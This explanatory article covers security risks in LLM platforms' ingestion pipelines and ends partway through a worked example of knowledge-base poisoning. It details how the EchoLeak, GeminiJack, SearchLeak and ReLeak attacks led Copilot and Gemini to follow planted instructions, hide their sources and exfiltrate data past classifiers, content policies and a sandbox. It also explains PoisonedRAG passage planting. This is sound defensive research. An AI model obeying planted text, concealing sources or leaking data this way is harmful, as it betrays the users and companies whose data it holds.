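# Security risks from retrieval, speech, image and OCR services in LLM platforms

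## How an LLM platform takes in documents, speech and images

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates text to follow it. By itself, it can use only what it learned in training and what someone types. An LLM platform is a deployed application built around an LLM, with its own databases, file handling and connected services. These services let a user ask about a contract, a recorded meeting, a photograph of a receipt or a web page. Retrieval services search documents and the web for relevant passages. Speech services turn sound into text, image services read or draw pictures, and document services extract text from files. If a file contains only a picture of its text, document services use optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from the pixels of an image or rendered page.

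All of these services except image generation handle ingested content, meaning any text, file, image or sound from outside that the platform reads on a user's behalf. The supplier who wrote a contract or the stranger who wrote a web page may have included something that targets the model, or the software that opens the file, without the user noticing. Some of the resulting risks are specific to language models, and others are decades old. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a platform does with a file after it is uploaded.

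### One PDF, from upload to answer

Open WebUI, a chat platform that organisations can host on their own machines, combines all of these services in one application. Suppose a user uploads a PDF of a supplier's contract to a knowledge base (the stored passages that retrieval searches) and asks when the company may cancel.

The platform must first extract text from the PDF. Many PDFs carry a text layer, the machine-readable text stored in the file, which can differ from what the page shows. A plain scan has only a picture of the page, so the platform needs OCR. The operator's settings determine whether the model reads the text layer or the OCR output. Open WebUI supports several extraction programs, and for one of them, Docling, it documents one switch that turns OCR on and another that forces OCR even on digital PDFs. Newer OCR may itself use a language model. Linagora's *Environment Variable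 Configuration* describes software that turns each page into an image and sends it, with a specialised prompt, to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. In that setup, a model that can follow instructions already reads the document during extraction.

Users rarely look at the text extracted from a file. Open WebUI shows the original file in its preview and keeps the extracted text in a separate tab, "Indexed text". Users can also miss a failed extraction. If the operator has chosen Mistral OCR, an outside service, and a call to it fails, the upload still succeeds, and Open WebUI indexes the file as a single passage containing an error message.

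Ingesting a file can involve many programs, each of which has to interpret bytes that an outsider chose. AarhusAI's *RAG architecture*, which documents a deployment built around Open WebUI, lists seven extraction engines, some running as separate services, and a routing mode that picks one for each document. Mistral AI has an ingestion toolkit with different extractors for PDFs, sound files, web pages, spreadsheets and emails. An operator can also do all the extraction in its own web service, which Open WebUI's *External Document Extraction* recommends for heavy workloads or for removing personal data before the text reaches the platform.

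Next the platform splits the text into passages. Their length is usually measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. According to Google Cloud's *Fine-tune RAG transformations*, Google's service by default cuts passages of 1,024 tokens with an overlap of 256, so that a clause near a cut keeps some of the text around it. Each passage therefore starts 768 tokens after the previous one, and a 10,000-token contract yields 13 passages.

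An embedding model converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning and lets software measure how similar two texts are. The platform stores these lists in a vector database. When the question arrives, the platform converts it with the same model because, according to Open WebUI's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)*, embeddings from different models occupy incompatible spaces and comparing them gives poor or meaningless results.

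The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding $\mathbf{q}$ and a passage with embedding $\mathbf{p}$, each a list of $n$ numbers, it is

$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{p})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For example, if a question is at (2, 1), a passage at (4, 2) scores 1, a passage at (1, 2) scores 0.8 and a passage at (−1, 2) scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Top-k retrieval sorts the passages by score and passes on the k highest, so with k = 2 it leaves out the passage at (−1, 2).

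Platforms often refine the ranking. Open WebUI can combine the vector search with a keyword search, use another model to re-rank the candidates, and discard those below a chosen score. Without such a threshold, top-k returns k passages however poor the match. The formula also does not include who wrote a passage or whether it is true, so an attacker who can add text to the collection only needs to outscore the honest passages on a given question. In knowledge-base poisoning, an attacker plants such passages for chosen questions to change the answers.

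To assemble the prompt, the platform inserts the selected passages into a template and puts the result in front of the user's question. Finding passages relevant to a question and placing them in the model's prompt before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model receives one long text made up of the operator's standing instructions, the template, pieces of the supplier's contract and the question. It writes an answer, which the interface displays with citations that open the source file. A chat interface also typically turns web addresses in the answer into clickable links and may load images from them.

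In its newer default mode, Open WebUI gives the model a list of attached files and tools for searching and opening them, instead of the traditional approach of pasting in passages beforehand. The model's output determines what the platform looks up next, so a passage the model reads early can influence what it reads later. Open WebUI also brings in YouTube transcripts and web pages, which typically take up 4,000 to 8,000 tokens or more each, including menus and footers.

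Most published attacks on this pipeline begin near its start. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 studies by the stage at which each attack or defence acts. Of the 64 attack papers, 42 describe planting content before retrieval, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers describe protecting the stored knowledge itself. The early stage's count is higher partly because they classified each attack by the first point the attacker touches. Experts also picked the studies from 552 eligible ones. The gap is probably too wide for these two choices to explain.

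### Speech and pictures

Sound can reach a language model as a transcript or directly. To produce a transcript, a decoder first unpacks the recording into a series of samples, and a speech-recognition model then writes out the words. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for OpenAI's Whisper model. All audio is resampled to 16,000 samples a second and divided into 30-second segments. Each segment is turned into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. One half of the network encodes this table and the other half writes text, token by token. The second half works much like a language model, so it can produce words that are likely but were never spoken. During development, Whisper tended to add plausible names for the speakers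 that were almost always wrong, until the team corrected this with further training.

Transcription can run on the platform's own server, in the user's browser or at a remote provider. Open WebUI's *Configuration* lists a local copy of Whisper as the default. According to Open WebUI, OpenAI will remove whisper-1, its hosted version of Whisper, from its API on 26 February 2027 and recommends gpt-transcribe for new installations. Wherever transcription runs, it returns ordinary text. In the set-up that Hugging Face's *Open WebUI* describes, this text appears in the chat's input field, as if the user had typed it.

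An audio-language model takes in sound without first transcribing it. It represents every text token as a list of numbers (also called an "embedding", though this kind represents a single token and isn't used for search), and sound can enter in the same form. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that turns each 80 milliseconds of audio into one such list, which the language model then uses as it uses text. *FireRedAudio* (2026) describes a similar design, with an encoder that starts from Whisper's. Google's Gemma 4 12B has no separate speech encoder. It cuts raw sound into 40-millisecond frames and maps each into the model's input space with a single linear step, according to *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026). With audio-language models, the platform has no transcript to inspect for suspicious sentences unless the operator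 makes one separately.

The platform processes images in much the same way. Software decodes the file into a grid of pixels and resizes the grid to dimensions the model accepts, so the model doesn't receive the original that the user sees. An encoder then converts patches of the resized grid into embeddings, which join the text in the model's input.

LLM platforms can also generate images, often with a program on another machine. One such program, ComfyUI, runs a workflow, which is a chain of nodes that each do one job, such as loading an image model, encoding the prompt or saving the result. Open WebUI's *ComfyUI*, a guide from the platform's user community, describes how to connect the two. The operator starts ComfyUI so that it accepts connections from other computers on the network, exports a workflow as a file and specifies in Open WebUI which node takes the prompt. For each request,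 Open WebUI replaces that node's text, submits the workflow and collects the finished images. By default, the language model writes the prompt. The guide leaves the access key blank unless the ComfyUI server requires one, so the server's security depends largely on who else can reach it over the network.

### Obeying, breaking and overreaching

Security failures in these services come in three forms, and each needs a different repair.

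A model may follow instructions placed in ingested content as if the user or operator had given them, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, who directs platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's platform that asks a model to score a CV. The CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Every conventional component may have worked as its programmers intended, with the parser extracting the text correctly and the platform delivering it to the right place.

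Attackers can exploit flaws in the software that reads the content. For example, a malformed image can make a decoder write outside the memory reserved for it, which lets the attacker run their own program on the server. This is called remote code execution. Path traversal is a simpler flaw, in which a crafted file name lets an attacker read or write outside the intended folder, for instance by including steps up to parent folders. Both attacks can succeed even when the language model behaves correctly, and both flaws can be fixed in the code.

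The service may act with more authority than the requester has. For example, a user with no access to a company's internal network could ask the platform to read an internal address, and the platform's server, which has access, would fetch the page. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses, often one inside the server's private network. Security engineers call such a server a confused deputy, a privileged component that an outsider can induce to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The fix is to check that the requester is allowed to take an action before the service takes it.

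Real attacks mix these. For example, a planted sentence may persuade the model to call a tool, which may then act with the victim's permissions. David C therefore advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. If an attack depends on an identifiable flaw, the flaw usually receives a public identifier (a CVE) and a severity score from 0 to 10 (a CVSS score).

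### Why the model cannot tell an instruction from data

SQL injection is a database attack that resembles indirect prompt injection. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the site pastes it into a query and runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the user's text separately. The database then treats the text as a value and never runs it as a command.

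A language model receives the operator's instructions, passages from a contract and the user's question as tokens in one sequence, with no separate channel for instructions. It calculates a likely next token from everything before it. A platform can put labels around the contract to mark it as data, and developers can train the model to give those labels weight. But the labels are also tokens, so they shift the probabilities without enforcing anything, and a sentence in the contract that reads like an order shifts them too. The same is true of sound and images, because their embeddings enter the same sequence.

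Willison, the software developer and blogger who coined the term "prompt injection", compares it to SQL injection because both come from joining trusted and untrusted text. David C agrees about the cause but calls the comparison dangerous, because it leads engineers to expect an equally complete fix. He thinks it quite possible that there will never be one, and wants designers to limit the damage a misled model can do. He says detection, training and labelling all help by adding a distinction between trusted and untrusted text to a technology that has no such distinction built in.

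His case is strong for current models, and partial protection looks weaker once repeated attempts are counted. Researchers measure these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts in an experiment that reach their goal. If a filter holds that rate to 5 per cent and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 of them has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Rewording a planted instruction for another attempt takes almost no effort.

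Until February 2023, researchers had mostly assumed that the user typed the malicious prompt. That month, in *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a model with retrieval would also take instructions from whoever wrote the retrieved text. They named this indirect prompt injection. In one of their demonstrations, web page text that the visitor could not see steered the behaviour of Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, in the sidebar of the Edge browser. They also described a short planted instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and built an example of a prompt inside an image.

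### What it takes to steal data

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together make data theft possible: the model has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. Security engineers call sending private data out to an attacker exfiltration. Following a stranger's instruction is not enough by itself to cause it.

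Suppose that the knowledge base also holds salary records, and that a hidden line in the uploaded contract tells the model to look up a salary and append it to the web address of an image on the attacker's server. If the interface loads the image automatically, the user's browser requests that address and the server logs the salary. This attack is zero-click, meaning it needs no action from the victim beyond normal use of the assistant. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) summarises EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which met all three conditions in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Data can also leak through links that the user has to click and requests that the model makes through a tool.

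This kind of theft fails if any one of the conditions is missing, although the hidden line could still falsify the answer about cancellation. The easiest condition to remove is usually the route for sending data out. A document assistant without private documents has little purpose, and one that reads only trusted text could not accept the supplier's contract. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and others, and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking that route. The planted text could still influence the model after such a fix, so an attacker who found another route could steal the data.

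## Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini Enterprise: retrieved messages that leak company data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's records. For each question, it retrieves passages from the employee's mailbox, Teams chats, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint (Microsoft's storage and document-sharing services). Only people inside the company can use Copilot, but an outsider can get text into its prompt by emailing an employee, because Copilot searches the mailbox.

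In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, told Microsoft that an attacker could steal company data this way with a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak. BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, a CVSS score of 9.3. Copilot met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, but Microsoft had installed defences against planted instructions and outgoing links. Most of the work in EchoLeak went into getting past these defences.

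### Getting the email retrieved

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later academic case study, lists the conditions for the attack. The attacker can email an employee but has no other access to the company. The email contains only text and no malware, so the spam filter lets it through. The employee doesn't have to open the email, but sometimes uses Copilot for ordinary work, such as summarising recent messages or finding information about a project.

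The email does nothing until Copilot retrieves part of it in answer to a question. In Aim Labs' own account, Ravia (2025) assumes for simplicity that Copilot searches by comparing embeddings. A short email then has a single embedding, and only questions close to it will retrieve the email. Ravia expected that guessing the employee's question would work poorly. To make retrieval likely, Aim Labs instead wrote one very long email, which the platform would cut into many passages, each with its own embedding. Ravia calls this RAG spraying.

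The passages need to be about different things. Suppose passage $i$ ranks high enough to be retrieved for a share $p_i$ of the employee's questions. For an email cut into $m$ passages, the share of questions that retrieve at least one of them is limited by

$$P(\text{at least one retrieved}) \le p_1+p_2+\dots+p_m$$

and it reaches that limit only if no question retrieves two of them. If each passage matches 2 per cent of questions, ten passages on separate topics can match up to 20 per cent. Ten copies of one passage still match only 2 per cent.

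Aim Labs first considered spreading the passages by altering characters, such as replacing some letters with digits. A language model can still understand such text, but the text's embedding may move a long way. The researchers tested this on OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-ada-002 and found that the cosine similarity between a text and its altered version could fall to 0.7, which is lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they couldn't work out which alterations would spread the passages well.

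They settled on a simpler method, an email with many sections, each headed as a guide to a common workplace topic such as onboarding or leave of absence. Every section repeated the same instructions. If an employee asked about parental leave, Copilot might therefore retrieve the attacker's text along with the real policy. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but doesn't give a retrieval rate, so it is hard to judge how long a real attacker would have had to wait.

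### Getting past the classifier

Microsoft runs classifiers that are meant to stop planted instructions before they reach the model. Its term for this threat, indirect prompt injection, is cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). The classifiers would probably have blocked an email that told Copilot to ignore its previous instructions and send data to a web address.

Aim Labs worded the email as a request to the employee who received it, without mentioning Copilot, assistants or AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia blames a shortage of training data, since good collections of real prompt injections are scarce and attackers can vary the topic, tone and language endlessly.

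More data would help, but the harder problem is that legitimate business emails are also full of instructions. Colleagues routinely ask each other to gather figures and put them in a particular format, and such a request becomes an attack only when a model with access to the mailbox reads it and acts on it. A classifier that looks only at wording would have to block many legitimate emails to catch this one. Ravia says that detecting it is inherently difficult, though not completely impossible.

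### Getting the data out

Copilot could not send an email by itself, so the attacker needed another way to receive the data. The planted text had the model add the most sensitive information in its context to the end of a web address on the attacker's server, so that any visit to the address would deliver the data.

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the interface converts into formatted text, links and images. To block malicious links, Microsoft filtered external links out of answers before displaying them. The filter caught links written in the usual form, with the address directly after the link's text, but missed a form that puts the address elsewhere in the answer. This gap alone gave Aim Labs an attack that worked if the employee clicked the link.

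Using an image made the click unnecessary because browsers load images automatically, and the filter also missed images written in the same alternative notation. The next obstacle was Copilot's content security policy, a list that a web page gives the browser of the addresses it may load content from. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, so the browser would refuse to load an image from it.

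But the list had nearly 30 entries, mostly for Microsoft's own services. Aim Labs searched these services for one that would fetch an outside address on request. A SharePoint feature did so, but only after the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim Labs then found a Teams service that needed no such acceptance. The model's answer now contained an image whose address pointed to Teams and included the attacker's address. The browser found Teams on the list and sent the request. Teams then contacted the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen data.

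This last step is a form of server-side request forgery, and it shows a general limit of content security policies. The browser checks only the address it contacts itself and cannot control what the server there does next. If an allowed service fetches addresses for anyone who asks, an attacker can use it to reach any site on the internet, including those the policy blocks. The company's own firewall would also have had little to detect, because the employee's computer had contacted only Microsoft.

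The email also included an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, which kept it out of Copilot's cited sources. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen at most a broken image. The stolen data could include anything in the model's context, such as the chat history, documents retrieved for the question, and the names of the user and the company.

Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for an attack in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. In this case, text from outside the company directed the model to data inside it. He argues that a narrower name than "prompt injection" can lead to narrower and better defences. He cites the stack overflow as a precedent. Once engineers had separated it from other memory errors, they could design stack canaries, values placed in memory that reveal the overflow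 before it does damage. The comparison is useful but probably too hopeful, because a program has no legitimate reason to overwrite a canary, while outside text can have a legitimate reason to refer to internal data, as when a supplier asks for the latest draft of a contract.

### Five months to a fix

Microsoft took until May 2025 to fix EchoLeak. Kundu reports in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that the company had a fix ready in April but held it back because its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. Microsoft had first tried to block the attack's routes in each affected application, but this failed because the model behaved unpredictably and there were many routes. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder, said the time taken was on the "very high side" for such a flaw.

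Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so companies using Copilot had nothing to install. It published its advisory on 11 June 2025, the day Aim Labs made the research public. Reddy and Gujral describe two of the changes. Microsoft began removing the overlooked style of link, as well as embedded images, from external content before the model reads it. It also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. If an administrator chooses such an option, Copilot can no longer answer questions there that depend on what the company's customers wrote.

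### GeminiJack: the same theft from Google's assistant

In December 2025 Noma Labs, the research team of the security company Noma Security, published a similar attack on Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's documents, mail and calendars. Noma called it GeminiJack. The attacker put instructions for the model in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation sent to an employee. When an employee later ran a routine search, the assistant retrieved the planted text along with the real results. The model followed the instructions, and company data leaked through the address of an image, as in EchoLeak.

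GeminiJack is strong evidence that EchoLeak wasn't just the result of Microsoft's mistakes. Google had built a different product around a different model, yet both attacks began with outside text in the search results and used an image address to send data out. Attacks could also enter by several routes, so a company that screened incoming email thoroughly would still have been open to one through a shared document, which its owner can edit after sharing it.

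Google went further than filtering and separated Vertex AI Search, a product for building search over a company's own data, from Gemini Enterprise, so the two no longer share model-driven workflows and retrieval. This leaves fewer places where planted text can reach a model with access to company data. But Gemini Enterprise still has to read documents from outsiders to answer employees' questions about them.

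### SearchLeak: the instruction in a link

SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis published in June 2026, attacked Copilot through a link. Varonis had already used a similar entry point against the consumer version of Copilot in an attack called Reprompt. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that a link to Copilot could contain a whole prompt, which Copilot ran as soon as the victim clicked. Links to search engines can contain search terms in the same way.

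Reprompt also got around Copilot's protection against data leaks, which applied only to the initial request, by having the model perform each action twice. The attacker's server then supplied further instructions based on the earlier answers, so an investigator who had only the original link couldn't have worked out what was stolen. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, which didn't affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

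*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that could steal emails, meeting details, private company data and MFA codes, the one-time codes people use with a password to log in. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* summarises the attack's three stages. First, a link to Copilot's search page carried a prompt that made the model search for particular data. The model's answer then contained an image tag, which the browser acted on before Microsoft's protection took effect. Finally, Bing relayed the data to the attacker.

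The middle stage relied on a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first. RBC-Ukraine's *Помилка Microsoft змусила Copilot довіряти хакерам*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica, explains that Microsoft wrapped each finished answer in tags that make the browser treat it as plain text. However, the interface displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so the page briefly contained the raw image tag, and the browser sent its request before the wrapping was added.

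Bing relayed the data in much the same way as Teams had in EchoLeak. Its "Search by Image" feature fetches a picture from an address that the user supplies, and Copilot's content security policy allowed requests to Bing. The policy that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing, so Microsoft had left it on the list when dealing with EchoLeak.

Severity ratings for SearchLeak ranged from medium to critical. Varonis called it critical. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft also rated it critical on its own severity scale, but Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is medium. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which is high. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the difference between the two scores to the click,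 which Microsoft counted as user interaction and the database did not.

The arithmetic confirms this. Both scores assume an attack over the network that is easy to carry out, needs no account, and exposes data without altering anything. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, these assumptions give

$$6.42\times0.56+8.22\times0.85\times0.77\times0.85\times U\approx3.60+4.57\,U$$

where $U$ is 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim has to act. The results are 7.48 and 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 and 6.5. Since the published attack does need a click, Microsoft's number follows the rules more closely. It is a poor guide to the danger all the same. The link led to a real microsoft.com address, so filters were unlikely to flag it and a careful employee had little reason to distrust it.

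The public records disagree about the type of flaw as well as its score. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a copy of the CVE record from 4 June, classifies it as command injection. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists the same identifier as missing authentication, with no user interaction. Neither label suggests that the attack involves a link, a race condition and a relay through Bing.

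### ReLeak: three more ways out

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three more zero-click attacks on Copilot that began with an email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts.

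TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* reports that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed the same instruction when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. EchoLeak had used much the same disguise almost two years earlier, and Microsoft's classifiers failed to stop it both times. The researchers then found three ways to get the data out, for which Infosecurity Magazine gives the identifiers and patch dates.

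| Way out | What contacted the attacker's server | Identifier | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in the answer | Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Link in a generated document | Microsoft's background processing | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Program written by the model | Copilot's code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

The image route closely resembles the last stage of SearchLeak. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* name Bing as the relay, while TechRadar names Teams. Aim Labs had already run into the content security policy in early 2025, although TechRadar describes it as Microsoft's response to EchoLeak. The policy was in place during EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, and researchers found a way round it each time.

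The policy did not apply when the attack used generated documents. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint. The planted instructions had it include a link containing the stolen data. A Microsoft service that inspects saved files then visited the link from Microsoft's own network. Because no browser was involved, no browser rule could block the request. Punto Informatico adds that the data could leave even after the chat had ended, when an employee watching the conversation would have seen nothing.

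The code interpreter lets Copilot write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated, and Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. According to TechRadar, however, settings inside the sandbox directed programs to use an intermediary for network access, and when Copilot's program removed those settings, it could connect directly to the internet. The restriction therefore worked only if the program left the settings in place, a weakness that an ordinary firewall rule outside the sandbox would have avoided. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 8.6.

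Each route worked independently, and the researchers didn't demonstrate all three together. They reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so no repair took longer than 109 days, which is faster than the response to EchoLeak. But Cato's researchers wrote that "too little progress has been made" since their earlier discovery.

### Separate bugs or one weakness?

The people who found these attacks mostly trace them to one weakness. Ravia attributes EchoLeak to general design flaws that other retrieval-based assistants share. Fortune (2025) compares the problem to the software vulnerabilities of the 1990s that let attackers take control of laptops and phones. Gruss believes a lasting solution requires fundamentally redesigning AI agents. Cato's researchers also consider the basic problem unresolved, because a model can still obey content that an attacker controls.

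These companies sell security products, so a flaw that no single patch can fix is good for their business. Ravia's account recommends Aim's own guardrails. But Willison, who doesn't sell such guardrails, reached a similar conclusion and called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

Each of the three ReLeak routes has its own CVE identifier in Microsoft's records, and Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives another to a separate Copilot flaw from May 2026. These separate identifiers are weak evidence of how Microsoft understands the underlying problem, because CVE identifiers track individual repairs. Microsoft's engineers could accept everything Ravia says and still need one for each patch. The company also treats prompt injection as a general threat and runs classifiers against it. Google's decision to separate two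 products suggests that it also saw a broader problem than a faulty filter.

These attacks do not all exploit the same weakness. A model that could perfectly distinguish instructions from retrieved data would have ignored the instructions in the EchoLeak and ReLeak emails and in GeminiJack's shared document. It would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the link placed the attacker's words where Copilot normally receives the user's own question. The page should have asked the user before running a prompt that came from a link, which ordinary web programming can do. RBC-Ukraine's article attributes SearchLeak to models' inability to recognise malicious instructions in outside content, which overlooks this difference.

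A second weakness let data leave the company, because Teams, Bing and the service that inspects saved files would all contact an address that an attacker had chosen. Microsoft can fix this without solving prompt injection, by restricting what its trusted services fetch at an outsider's request. Reviewing every service on the allowed list after EchoLeak might have prevented the last stage of SearchLeak. So the patches seem too narrow even as fixes for conventional bugs.

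The attacks that arrive in retrieved text still strongly suggest a shared weakness. Microsoft closed particular routes for leaking data after EchoLeak, but the same kind of email could then leak data through other features, such as document creation and code execution. Every feature that lets Copilot act on something outside the chat is a possible route, and Microsoft has good commercial reasons to keep adding such features. The United Nations University (UNU) also describes CoSnitch, an attack that used long-term memory in the consumer version of Copilot and that Microsoft patched in August 2026. When the user asked for a summary, a web page planted instructions in the assistant's memory, and they remained there even after the user changed their password.

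More searching finds more bugs even in a product that is improving, so the growing number of discoveries doesn't prove that Copilot is becoming less safe. The same two research groups found most of these flaws, and Cato's team had AI agents to help with the search in 2026.

### No known victims

Nobody has reported a criminal use of EchoLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak. Aim Labs knew of no customers affected by EchoLeak, and according to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed there were none. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes SearchLeak as a research demonstration with no reports of active exploitation, and STAR Labs lists its status as "Not Exploited". Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

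Aim Labs and Cato knew of no victims, but that is weak evidence that there were none, because they could see their own tests but not other people's mailboxes. Microsoft's assurance about EchoLeak is stronger evidence because Microsoft runs Copilot and also ran the services that relayed the data, so its logs could contain traces of an attack. How much stronger depends on which requests it recorded and how far back it searched, and Ravia's account doesn't cover either.

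Victims would have found these attacks hard to notice. EchoLeak worked even if the victim never opened the email, Copilot's answer didn't cite the email, and the outgoing request went to a Microsoft address. SearchLeak left somewhat more evidence for a company to find. ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for Copilot search links containing unusual text and for abnormal connections to Bing's image service.

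Reddy and Gujral's title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. Since there are no known victims, "real-world" here means that Aim Labs demonstrated the attack on a product that thousands of companies used, which is much more convincing than a test on a model in a laboratory. The demonstration did not show that criminals could or would use the attack profitably. They would have needed to find the flaw themselves, and Fortune reports that Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. The effort needed to find the flaw may have been customers' main protection before the fix, and AI agents that write and test prompts, like those Cato used for ReLeak, are likely to reduce it.

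## Poisoned knowledge bases: planted passages that change the answer

Knowledge-base poisoning uses retrieved text to make the assistant give a wrong answer, whereas the attacks on Copilot and Gemini Enterprise used it to steal data. The planted passages can consist entirely of ordinary false statements, so a filter for commands aimed at the model may miss them.

Most later work builds on an experiment in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published at USENIX Security 2025). The attacker chooses a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer for the platform to give, such as Tim Cook. The attacker can add a few passages to the knowledge base but can't read it or query the platform's model. In the harder version of the test, the attacker also doesn't know which embedding model the platform uses.

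### Two conditions for a planted passage

Let $q$ be the chosen question, $a^*$ the false answer, $D$ the honest knowledge base and $\Gamma$ the set of planted passages. Write $R_k(q; D\cup\Gamma)$ for the $k$ passages that the platform retrieves, and $M(q, C)$ for the model's answer when it reads the passages $C$. A planted passage $p$ should meet a retrieval condition and a generation condition:

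$$p \in R_k(q;\, D\cup\Gamma) \qquad\text{and}\qquad M(q,\{p\}) = a^*$$

The retrieval condition requires $p$ to rank among the top $k$ passages for the question. The generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when $p$ is its only context. In practice the model usually receives $p$ alongside other passages, but Zou and colleagues reasoned that a passage that produces the false answer on its own is more likely to do so when other passages are present.

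The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question would rank very high but contain no answer. The attack therefore joins two pieces of text, $p = s \oplus i$, where $s$ gets the passage retrieved and $i$ supplies the false information. To produce $i$, the researchers had GPT-4 write about 30 words supporting the false answer, then checked that a model reading only those words gave the false answer. This took one to three attempts on average. For $s$ they used the question itself, because no other text is more similar to it. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model can instead tune $s$ to raise the similarity score, but this brought no consistent improvement.

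The researchers tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three public collections. Natural Questions and HotpotQA came with 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO with 8.8 million from web documents. They planted five passages per question, and the platform retrieved five. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack success rates were 97, 99 and 91 per cent. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, the rates ranged from 88 to 99 per cent when the attacker didn't know the embedding model. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. The rates slightly overstate the attack's success, because a reply counted if the false answer appeared anywhere in it. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies to Natural Questions themselves, its rate fell from 97 to 92 per cent.

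A planted passage works best when it contains both the question and the false statements. On Natural Questions, copies of the question alone filled the top five retrieval results but produced the false answer only 3 per cent of the time. The false statements alone produced it 69 per cent of the time, and the rate was no higher because only about half of them were retrieved.

### A worked example

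Suppose an employee asks how much notice the company must give to cancel a supplier's contract. The contract requires 90 days. The supplier wants the company to miss the deadline, so it has planted five passages that give the notice period as 30 days. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Rank | Passage | Notice period stated | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted passage A | 30 days | 0.94 |
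| 2 | Planted passage B | 30 days | 0.93 |
| 3 | Planted passage C | 30 days | 0.92 |
| 4 | Planted passage D | 30 days | 0.91 |
| 5 | Planted passage E | 30 days | 0.90 |
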